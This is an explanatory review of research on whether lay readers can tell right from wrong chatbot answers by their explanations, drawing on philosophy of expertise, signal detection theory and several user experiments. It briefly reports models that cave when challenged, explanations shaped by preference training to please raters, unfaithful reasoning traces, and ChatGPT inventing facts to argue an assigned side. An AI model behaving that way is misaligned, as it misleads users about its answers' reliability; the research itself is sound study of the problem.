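# Can non-experts judge AI answers by the quality of their reasoning?

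## What does it mean to judge an answer by its reasoning?

People often ask chatbots about things they know little about, such as a clause in a lease or the result of a blood test. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large collections of text how to produce their own. They usually explain their answers, often in steps, and readers must use what is on the screen to decide whether to believe the answer. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and philosophy have studied how well non-experts can do this. A non-expert (or lay reader, or novice) is someone who could not reliably answer the question unaided, whatever their general education, so a heart surgeon with a question about contract law is a non-expert.

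Suppose someone wants to run a 2,000-watt heater in the garage all evening from an extension reel, with most of the cable still coiled on the drum, and asks a chatbot whether that is safe. The chatbot answers that it is, and gives five steps:

1. On a 230-volt supply, a 2,000-watt heater draws about 8.7 amperes.
2. The cable, when it lies flat, can carry 13 amperes.
3. The heat that a cable gives off depends on the current through it and on its resistance.
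4. Coiling changes neither of these, so the cable gets no hotter on the drum than it would lying flat.
5. Since 8.7 is less than 13, the reel can run the heater safely.

The fourth step is false. Coiling doesn't change the current or the resistance, but the loops of cable trap one another's heat, so the cable gets hotter and its insulation can melt. This is why makers of extension reels set a much lower load limit for coiled use.

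A reader judging this response could be judging any of four things. The first is whether the answer is correct, which here means whether the reel will overheat. The second is whether the explanation is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its steps support the conclusion. The third is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led the model to say yes. The fourth is the chatbot's general competence, such as how often it gets electrical questions right.

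An answer can be right even when its reasoning is unsound. Had the question been about a 60-watt lamp, the same kind of argument would have led to a right answer, with the fourth step still false. Finding a bad step is therefore a reason to stop relying on the explanation, but it does not prove the answer wrong. Faithfulness is a separate matter. The model may have answered yes because many texts about extension reels mention heaters, and then generated some physics to go with it. If the mistake about coiling did drive the answer, the explanation is faithful but unsound. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as the supporting detail that comes with an answer, and assumes nothing about how well that detail describes the way the model got there. Soundness matters most to the person in the garage, because the cable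 could still overheat even if the model described its mistaken reasoning faithfully. Faithfulness matters more to someone who is auditing the model. A chatbot competent enough to get 95 wiring questions in 100 right has earned some trust, but that record does not show whether this particular answer is right.

### The novice's problem

The underlying problem is much older than chatbots. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could judge between two self-described experts who contradict each other. Unlike a scientist evaluating a colleague, Goldman's novice has no opinions in the field, or none that she trusts enough to use, and cannot become an expert before she has to decide. John Hardwig had described the layperson's reliance on experts as blind.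 Goldman thought this too bleak, and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might still have: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Of the items on that list, the arguments are closest to a chatbot's explanation, and Goldman was cautious about them. An expert's case mixes exoteric statements, which lie outside the field and which a novice may be able to check, with esoteric statements, which belong to the field and which a novice cannot verify from personal knowledge. Goldman presumed that esoteric statements make up a large share of most expert arguments. Even a novice who accepts all the premises may be unable to tell how strongly they support the conclusion.

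In the extension reel example, most adults can check the division in step one and the comparison in step five. Step four is esoteric, though it contains no word that a lay reader would need to look up. Goldman calls a statement semantically esoteric when a novice does not understand it, and epistemically esoteric when the novice understands it but cannot assess its truth. The epistemic kind is probably more dangerous for a reader, because people who meet strange notation at least notice that they don't understand it.

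Whether a claim is esoteric also depends on when and where a person judges it. In Goldman's example, only a specialist in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, someone can walk to the garage and find the maker's limit for coiled cable printed on the drum. This is why Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Once a repair has worked, people who could never have proposed it can see that the mechanic was right.

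An argument can justify a novice's belief in two ways. Goldman calls the justification direct when the novice has good grounds for accepting the premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion, and believes the conclusion on that basis. It is indirect when the novice reasons from the way someone argues. The novice infers from the speaker's performance that the speaker has more expertise than the rival, and therefore that the speaker's conclusion is more likely to be true. This indirect inference doesn't require the novice to know whether the esoteric premises are true.

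Goldman described an exchange between two experts in which the first offers an apparent rebuttal whenever the second presents evidence, but the second never offers one in return. He called this advantage dialectical superiority, and said he meant more than skill in debate. A novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but a plausible explanation for the imbalance is that the first expert knows more about the subject or has better methods for using what she knows. Goldman treated dialectical superiority as an indicator that could mislead.

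A quick, smooth reply might also suggest expertise, since an expert who answers at once has perhaps met the objection before and thought it through. Goldman is much less confident about this sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who had warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide wherever there is a lucrative market for it, as in adversarial courts. Once a novice knows that coaching could have produced the same performance, expertise is no longer the best explanation, and the performance is much weaker evidence of it.

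Later philosophers have disagreed, and Anderson took a more hopeful view in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012). She accepted that ordinary citizens cannot directly assess complex scientific reasoning, but argued that they can reliably judge which scientists are trustworthy and what those scientists agree on. Taking global warming as her test case, she concluded that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web could easily apply her criteria. Some of those criteria concern conduct in argument. A layperson can discover, for instance, that a party to the dispute evades peer review or shows what Anderson called dialogic irrationality, such as repeating a claim after others have refuted it without ever answering the refutation. She also acknowledged that American public opinion still lagged behind the scientific consensus.

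Levy (2024) is much less hopeful in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He grants that watching people argue can weed out those who barely know the subject. But in the disputes where laypeople most need help, both sides have practised speakers, and a rebuttal that convinces a layperson shows familiarity with the subject and rhetorical skill. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. More broadly, he claims that people can use criteria like Goldman's only to extend trust they already have. The criteria help people who rely on good sources find more of them, but they do little for people who are at a loss or already trust the wrong people.

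Neither side of this exchange has much empirical evidence behind it. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, note that nobody has yet given a systematic empirical account of how novices choose which experts to trust, and that philosophers after Goldman have tended to assume a competent and unbiased novice. The closest evidence they find comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who reviewed research on how people evaluate messages of all kinds. According to Mercier, people check a claim against what they already believe, but they also weigh the arguments for it, so a strong argument can persuade them to accept even an unwelcome conclusion. They also consider the source's past performance and how much effort it probably put into providing good information. This gives some support to the idea that lay readers respond to the quality of reasoning, though Pérez-González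 and Jiménez-Buedo add that people depart from this pattern in systematic ways.

### When the speaker is a language model

Goldman's indirect route depends on facts about people. A person needs time and study to come up with good replies, so someone who has one for every objection has probably done the work. A language model can produce another reply with almost no effort, and it can argue as fluently for a claim as against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used this ability in an experiment with difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. For one group of participants, a model, DeepSeek V3, wrote explanations arguing that a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. For another group, the same model wrote arguments both for and against the answer.

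A chatbot's user also usually has no rival expert to listen to, so they can't learn from the difference between two performances as Goldman's novice does. Users can raise objections themselves, but a non-expert's objections are a weak test, and the response may reveal little. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which LLMs often changed their answers when people challenged them or merely repeated the question. A human expert who gave way that easily would look unsure of the subject, but a model may back down whether its first answer was right or wrong. Some researchers have tried to supply a rival by having two AI systems debate each other.

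Readers also cannot draw the same conclusions from the manner of a chatbot's reply as from a human adviser's. A human adviser who is out of their depth may hesitate or go vague at the awkward point, and a three-page worked solution suggests that the person put in effort. The chatbot states the false step about the coiled cable in the same even tone as the true ones, and Palod and colleagues note that fabricated content in LLM outputs is often indistinguishable from correct content in tone and fluency. A chatbot can also fill a page in seconds, so the length of its answer is not evidence of care. Readers therefore have very little evidence with which to apply Mercier's diligence check.

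Brewer's worry about a market for demeanour also applies to LLMs, perhaps more strongly. Developers commonly have people compare a model's responses, then train the model to give the kind they prefer. Kim and colleagues suggest that this helps to account for the explanations LLMs give by default, because psychologists have found that people favour longer, more detailed explanations. Preference training shapes the manner of every answer a model gives, whereas a trial lawyer coaches one witness for one case. It also rewards whatever pleases the people comparing responses, who may not be able to tell when a step is false.

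A chatbot user also needs to find out something different from Goldman's novice, who wants to know which of two people has more expertise. The user can often assume that the model draws on far more information than they have, and an impressive explanation only confirms this. They need to know whether this particular answer is one of the model's mistakes. The quality of the argument helps with that only if it differs between the model's right and wrong answers and the reader can notice the difference. If the model's arguments are equally good in both cases, their quality can't serve as indirect evidence, and the reader has to judge the answer directly by working through the steps.

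On the direct route, a chatbot has one advantage over an expert witness, because it will rephrase its answer as often as anyone likes. Kim and colleagues observed people answering questions with ChatGPT's help and offered them sample follow-up requests, including "Explain step by step" and "Explain like I'm five". Such requests can remove semantic esotericness almost entirely. They do much less to reduce epistemic esotericness, since putting step four in simpler words would make it easier to understand but leave it just as false.

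### What readers see, and what it might do to them

What users see in 2026 varies by product. Nearly all products show explanations. Many models also generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the trace and withhold the trace itself, while DeepSeek R1 gives access to the full trace. A reasoning summary is shorter and tidier than the trace, and a different model may have written it. In their experiment, Palod and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to summarise DeepSeek R1's traces.

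The three kinds of text relate differently to the answer. A trace comes before the answer and so may have helped produce it, although researchers have found reasons to doubt that traces faithfully reflect a model's computation. An explanation that a model writes after settling on an answer can only defend that answer. A summary is an edited text, and its readers cannot tell from it whether false starts in the original were left out. The reasoning in any of these texts may be sound or unsound.

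Kim and colleagues describe two opposed expectations that researchers have had about this situation. Some have argued that explanations should help people spot wrong answers. A five-step explanation of the answer about the extension reel gives the reader five chances to notice a problem, while a bare "yes" gives none. Anyone who has felt the warmth of a coiled cable may well question the fourth step. Even a reader with no electrical knowledge may notice that two statements in an explanation contradict each other.

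Others expect explanations to make people more likely to believe any answer, right or wrong. On this view, many readers never work through the steps. They go by how fluent the text is or by superficial signs of expertise, or they assume that a system that explains itself is probably trustworthy. Those who do read closely may still not know enough to spot the error. The two views lead to different predictions about wrong answers like the one about the reel. If explanations expose errors, people who read all five steps should accept the unsafe advice less often than people who see only the "yes", but if explanations mainly persuade, they should accept it more often.

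## How can a study tell informed judgement from mere persuasion?

To decide between the two views of explanations, researchers need to show people right answers as well as wrong ones, with and without the steps. If they tested only the wrong advice about the extension reel, and fewer people accepted it after reading the steps, they couldn't tell whether the steps had exposed the error or only made people warier of everything the chatbot tells them. People who can judge the reasoning will reject more of the wrong answers after reading the steps and go on accepting the right ones. If the steps merely persuade people or put them off, acceptance of right and wrong answers will rise or fall together.

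A study cannot tell informed judgement from persuasion just by asking people how much they trust the AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of them with novices, on whether people follow AI advice when they should. They argue that trust ratings reveal little about this. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or follow one they distrust because they have nothing better to go on.

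Higher accuracy can also come from persuasion alone. If an AI is right nine times in ten, a person who accepts every answer unread will be right just as often. An explanation that persuades more people to do this will raise the group's accuracy, but Raees and Papangelis count such behaviour as compliance. More generally, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out, the more often people follow an AI, the closer their accuracy comes to the AI's own. This benefits anyone who would do worse alone, but it doesn't depend on reading the argument.

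Assistance may have large effects even when average accuracy doesn't change. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. Some forms of assistance helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives separate results for 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

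### Two rates and a measure of discrimination

A study needs to measure at least the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept (the false acceptance rate). Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, combines the two into a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to spot an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

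The theory assumes that each answer leaves the reader with an impression of how sound it is. These impressions vary, but if the reader has any ability to discriminate, right answers make a stronger impression on average. The reader accepts every answer whose impression passes some threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in standard deviations:

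d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Someone who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2, while someone who accepts 84% of both has a d′ of 0.

A second quantity, the criterion c, describes the threshold. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two z-values, and a negative c means that the person accepts answers readily. A reader who accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1 and a c of zero. Another who accepts 84% and 50% also has a d′ of about 1, but is more trusting, with a c of −0.5. Neither d′ nor c measures calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy, which Mark Steyvers and colleagues measure separately from discrimination.

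Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had advice from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in d′. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence before they declared a theme present, and the shift was largest among those who also received an explanation. A comparison of accuracy alone would have missed this shift, so studies need to measure the threshold separately from d′. The lower threshold was for declaring a theme present, so it does not mean that people accepted more of the AI's answers. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to their threshold.

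### The exam-problem experiment

Palod and colleagues designed their experiment to separate right answers from wrong ones. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them problems from the JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes. The participants knew enough science to engage with an explanation, but the researchers expected few of them to be able to check the answers themselves. Each person saw eight problems with DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation, or arguments for and against the answer.

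In their abstract, Palod and colleagues claim that traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only the two-sided format improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. They do not report d′, but we can calculate it from their other figures. Because half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.9% of right answers and judged 53.8% of all answers correctly, so they must have accepted 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%, of the wrong ones. We calculated the last three columns of the table.

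| Shown to participants | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Answer and summary of trace | 64.6% | 52% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Answer and full trace | 76.0% | 55% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

These figures do not support the claim about the two-sided format. The full trace has a marginally higher d′, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The groups differed in how readily they accepted answers, with trace readers accepting both right and wrong ones about 8 points more often. Compared with readers who saw only the bare answer, trace readers accepted right answers 15 points more often but wrong answers only about 2 points more often. If the trace had worked by persuasion alone,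 both rates should have risen by roughly the same amount.

With the summary, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone, although Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided format achieved both. Their table of acceptance rates, which differs slightly from the derived figures, shows that people accepted 66.0% of right answers with the summary against 60.4% with the answer alone, and 51.0% of wrong answers against 54.2%. People did accept the smallest share of wrong answers with the two-sided format, which is a reason to prefer it when acting on a wrong answer would be harmful. Other researchers have tried different two-sided formats.

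All these differences are uncertain, because 25 people judging eight answers each give only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for d′ would run from about 0.2 to 0.9 with the full trace and from about −0.2 to 0.5 with the answer alone. A study would need roughly 90 people in each of those two groups to reliably detect a true gap as large as the one between them. The gap between the full trace and the two-sided format is too small for any experiment of this kind to confirm.

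The significance tests in the appendix compare each of the other groups with the two-sided one. People shown the full trace were about as accurate as those shown the two-sided explanation (odds ratio 1.01, p = .93). People shown the bare answer were less accurate (p = .032), although the interval for the raw difference of 7.3 percentage points runs from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. People were also more likely to accept wrong answers after a one-sided explanation than after a two-sided one (p = .017). Of the twelve comparisons on accuracy and acceptance, only these two fell below the usual .05 threshold. Palod and colleagues did not test the full trace directly against the bare answer, a comparison needed to support the claim that traces fail to inform people.

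The choice of problems adds further uncertainty. Four of the eight were the same for everyone, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, so about half of the judgements of wrong answers concern two problems. If the trace for one of them contained an obvious slip, it could have raised the score on wrong answers considerably. The statistical model allows for differences in difficulty between problems, but two problems can't represent the many ways a solution can go wrong.

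For non-experts, the most relevant results come from problems that participants said they could not solve. On these, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the full trace, 57.0% with the summary, 56.7% with the two-sided format, 51.2% with the one-sided explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone. When participants thought they might solve the problem given time, accuracy was highest with the two-sided format, at 64.0%. These percentages come from even smaller groups, so the order could easily change in another sample. But the results don't suggest that participants who said they could not solve a problem judged answers less accurately with a full trace than with no reasoning.

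Participants also answered yes or no to whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They called the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time and the full trace only 56.5%, although a separate model had written the explanation afterwards. In counts reconstructed from the published percentages, participants accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they called a trace helpful, compared with about 53% and 22% when they called it unhelpful. Satisfied readers may stop looking for mistakes. However, participants gave this rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

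### How often the AI is right

Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers wrong. They reasoned that with a nearly perfect model, people who believed everything would usually be right and every format would look good. This makes differences in judgement easier to see, but also makes judging look more useful than it would be with a more accurate model.

Suppose that people read full traces from an AI that is right 95% of the time, and accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Out of 1,000 answers, they accept 722 of the 950 right ones and about 28 of the 50 wrong ones. They reject the other 250, of which only about 22, or about 9%, are wrong. Their verdicts are correct 74% of the time, but would be correct 95% of the time if they accepted every answer.

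At these rates, once the AI is right more than about 65% of the time, readers would give more correct verdicts by accepting every answer than by judging each one. Readers with a d′ of 0.6 who chose the best threshold for a 95% accurate AI would accept practically every answer. Even a d′ of 2, far beyond anything in the experiment, would raise the share of correct verdicts only from 95% to about 96%.

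The AI's accuracy also affects false trust, the measure that Palod and colleagues put first, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 41.9% with the full trace, but it would be under 4% in the example with 1,000 answers, even though the readers tell right answers from wrong ones just as well. False trust rates therefore can't be compared between experiments with different shares of wrong answers.

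Counting correct verdicts treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they seldom are. A person who wrongly rejects safe advice about the reel loses a minute checking the limit printed on the drum, while someone who wrongly accepts unsafe advice may start a fire. In the example, rejected answers are wrong 9% of the time and accepted answers 4% of the time, so a reader who can check quickly could sensibly use even weak suspicions to decide what to check first.

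Experimenters typically show people many more wrong answers than this. Half the answers were wrong in Palod and colleagues' study, 30% in Benk and Miller's, and 23% across ten datasets reanalysed in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). With many wrong answers, researchers can estimate the false acceptance rate reasonably well and compare formats under the same conditions, but they cannot infer from such a study that a format would improve decisions made with a much more accurate AI.

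The rates might also change. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people looking for a target missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rarer. If readers treat mistakes the same way, they will accept a larger share of wrong answers from a model that is rarely wrong than they did in the laboratory. A very accurate model's few mistakes may also be harder to spot than a weaker model's average mistake.

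### What judgement is worth

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, account for the AI's accuracy and the stakes from the start. They treat the person as choosing between the AI's recommendation and the one the person would have made alone. They measure reliance only where these differ, because someone who agrees with the AI from the outset may or may not be relying on it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes.

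Guo and colleagues then compare people's actual score with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the score from the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following one's own opinion. The benchmark is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses case by case. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that judgement could add. Scores can be in any unit of payoff, so a serious outcome, such as a fire, can count for more than a minor one, such as a wasted minute.

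Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 questions. The AI gets 70 right and the person 60, so the baseline is 70. They disagree on 50 questions. The rational decision-maker follows the AI on 30 of these and gets 82 of the 100 right, while the real person follows it on 35 and gets 71. Part of this shortfall comes from following the AI too often. To measure that part, Guo and colleagues calculate what the rational decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI on 35 questions. If that score is 81, the person lost one point this way, which is called the reliance loss. The other ten points are the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. Dividing each loss by the 12 points between the baseline and the rational decision-maker's 82 gives about 8% and 83%.

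This way of scoring changes how one reads some well-known experiments. In a study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. According to Berger and colleagues, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Guo and colleagues found that always following the AI would have scored higher than the participants did in every condition they analysed, and that the benchmark was only slightly higher still. Judgement could add so little that researchers could learn hardly anything from the experiment about how well people combine their own opinion with an AI's.

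Gagan Bansal and colleagues had avoided this problem by choosing an AI about as accurate as their participants. When people answered law-school admission questions with the AI's help, explanations improved their performance if the AI was right and worsened it if the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people were relying on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have recovered little of it.

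Berger and colleagues also looked only at cases where people first disagreed with the AI, but used d′. Across their ten datasets, which ranged from skin cancer images to deepfake videos, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.4, close to the values in the exam-problem experiment. But these people had a much higher threshold for accepting the AI's answer, with a c of about 0.6, whereas every group in the exam experiment leaned towards acceptance. This may be partly because they had already formed an opinion. Four of the datasets included explanations, such as highlighted words and example cases, but these did not clearly change d′ overall.

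The decision-theoretic measure requires the answers people would have given alone, so it is hard to use with non-experts. Most participants in the exam experiment gave no answer of their own, because Palod and colleagues asked for one only when someone claimed to know it immediately. Guo and colleagues also point out that an explanation adds nothing for their rational decision-maker, who has already drawn every useful conclusion from the question and the AI's answer. Real readers cannot do that, so an explanation may still help them use information they already had. Guo and colleagues suggest that an explanation would help more if it showed when the AI tends to be right, instead of only describing how the AI reached its decision.

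## Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

In most experiments, explanations modestly increase how often people accept wrong answers, and usually how often they accept right ones as well. In signal detection terms, explanations mainly lower the threshold for accepting an answer and leave people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones roughly unchanged.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reported three experiments, including the one with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers. Those who passed a screening test either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the LSAT questions correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score, while others also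 saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the answer, and for the LSAT questions, it was a written argument of one or two sentences.

Explanations did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. But Bansal and colleagues found that on the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these two effects nearly cancelled out.

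The LSAT is the closest of the three tasks to a chatbot conversation, but the AI didn't write the arguments. One of the researchers condensed the explanations in a test-preparation book, then wrote an argument in the same style for every wrong option. Participants may therefore have had fewer signs of weak reasoning to notice than if the AI had explained its own wrong answers.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation were 5% more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that most people could judge correctly alone. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people relied on the AI less after seeing it make a few obvious blunders. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants who judged book reviews said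 they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered LSAT questions. Non-experts seldom get such prompt feedback, and they may not recognise the AI's blunders.

### When a language model writes the argument

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 factual claims were true. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors had used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other people. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Another also saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, and a third also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, had the same passages and gave the right verdict 78% of the time.

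On average, ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy from 59% with the claim alone to 74%, about the same as the passages (73%). People who read the explanation needed about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help.

That 14-point gap is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. It is only borderline statistically significant, because each group had just 16 people and individuals differed widely. More importantly, the group without help saw neither ChatGPT's explanation nor its verdict. Some of the harm may therefore have come from being told the wrong answer, and the experiment can't show how much the explanation added.

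Si and colleagues also tried a contrastive format, in which ChatGPT argued both that the claim was true and that it was false. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right. If we count agreement with ChatGPT's original verdict as acceptance, even though readers of the contrastive format never saw that verdict, d′ was about 0.75 in both groups. Seeing both sides made people less likely to agree with ChatGPT, but no better at telling when it was wrong.

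The free-text comments show why people often found it hard to choose between two arguments. About 42% of the comments mentioned which side seemed stronger, but ChatGPT could make the wrong side look strong by inventing a fact. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, the supporting argument repeated that rank and the opposing one gave the true rank, fifth. A reader who didn't already know the rank had no obvious way to decide between them. In another 27% of comments, people said that both arguments led to the same conclusion. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, which revealed the answer.

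People who saw only the Wikipedia passages reached the same verdict as ChatGPT on 79% of the claims it got right and 46% of those it got wrong. People who also saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation agreed with it on 87% and 57%, respectively. Again, both rates rose and d′ hardly changed.

### The experiment of Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues compared an AI's answer on its own with the same answer plus an explanation, a comparison missing from the fact-checking study. Their 308 participants answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", a fictional language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants didn't know the proportion and received no feedback. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources once.

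The researchers wanted questions that most people couldn't answer. They wrote 32 based on books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half of them answered correctly. To get explanations, they asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. They then removed the explanations to create the bare answers.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Finally, they could write a follow-up question or say they were satisfied.

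| Shown with the answer | Agreed, answer right | Agreed, answer wrong | Justification rating, right / wrong | Asked a follow-up, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 / 2.81 | 71.4% / 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 / 5.51 | 28.2% / 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 / 3.90 | 34.4% / 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 / 5.44 | 12.7% / 25.6% |

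When responses had no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. The increase for wrong answers is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 11 points if we treat the judgements as independent. The evidence is firmer when we average over responses with and without sources. Explanations then raised agreement with right answers by about 9 points and with wrong answers by about 7, with an interval of roughly 2 to 11 points for the wrong ones. So explanations mostly made people more willing to agree with any answer, and did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

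People distinguished even less between right and wrong answers in their ratings. An explanation roughly doubled the justification rating, and when it came without sources, the effect was the same for right and wrong answers. Explanations also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is one of the few ways a non-expert can probe an answer. After an explanation, most people did not want to ask one.

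When Theta gave no explanation, sources, by contrast, increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, although people opened the sources in only about a quarter of cases. Kim and colleagues note that the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's links.

All these percentages come from difficult questions, whose wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones even without an explanation (first row of the table). More than half of the people in the pilot chose the wrong answers with no AI involved, so many of those who agreed with Theta's wrong answers might have given them anyway. Explanations might have a larger or smaller effect on questions where people have no misleading intuition.

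### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. In another, the answer was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but the explanation gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Readers could catch these errors without any expertise by comparing the answer with the numbers below it.

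People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. They also rated the contradictory explanations slightly lower, at 5.13 against 5.59. So at least some people read the text closely enough for its content to matter, though people still accepted most of the answers that the explanations undermined. They agreed with wrong answers at a similar rate (73%) when there was no explanation, so the contradictions seem mostly to have cancelled the persuasive effect of explaining.

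We should be more cautious about this result than the main one. Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in ChatGPT's output rather than inserting them, so they were comparing three questions with nine others. If people were already less drawn to the wrong answers on those three questions, that would account for some of the gap. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether people would also reject a right answer because its explanation contained one.

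The earlier fact-checking study by Si and colleagues offers some support. When people correctly rejected one of ChatGPT's wrong explanations, the most common reason they gave, in 40.7% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then listed details that confirmed it. One participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

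### Later replications and contrary results

Several experiments from 2026 have generally found that explanations make people rely more on AI answers, including wrong ones. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Some people saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw a written explanation. The explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

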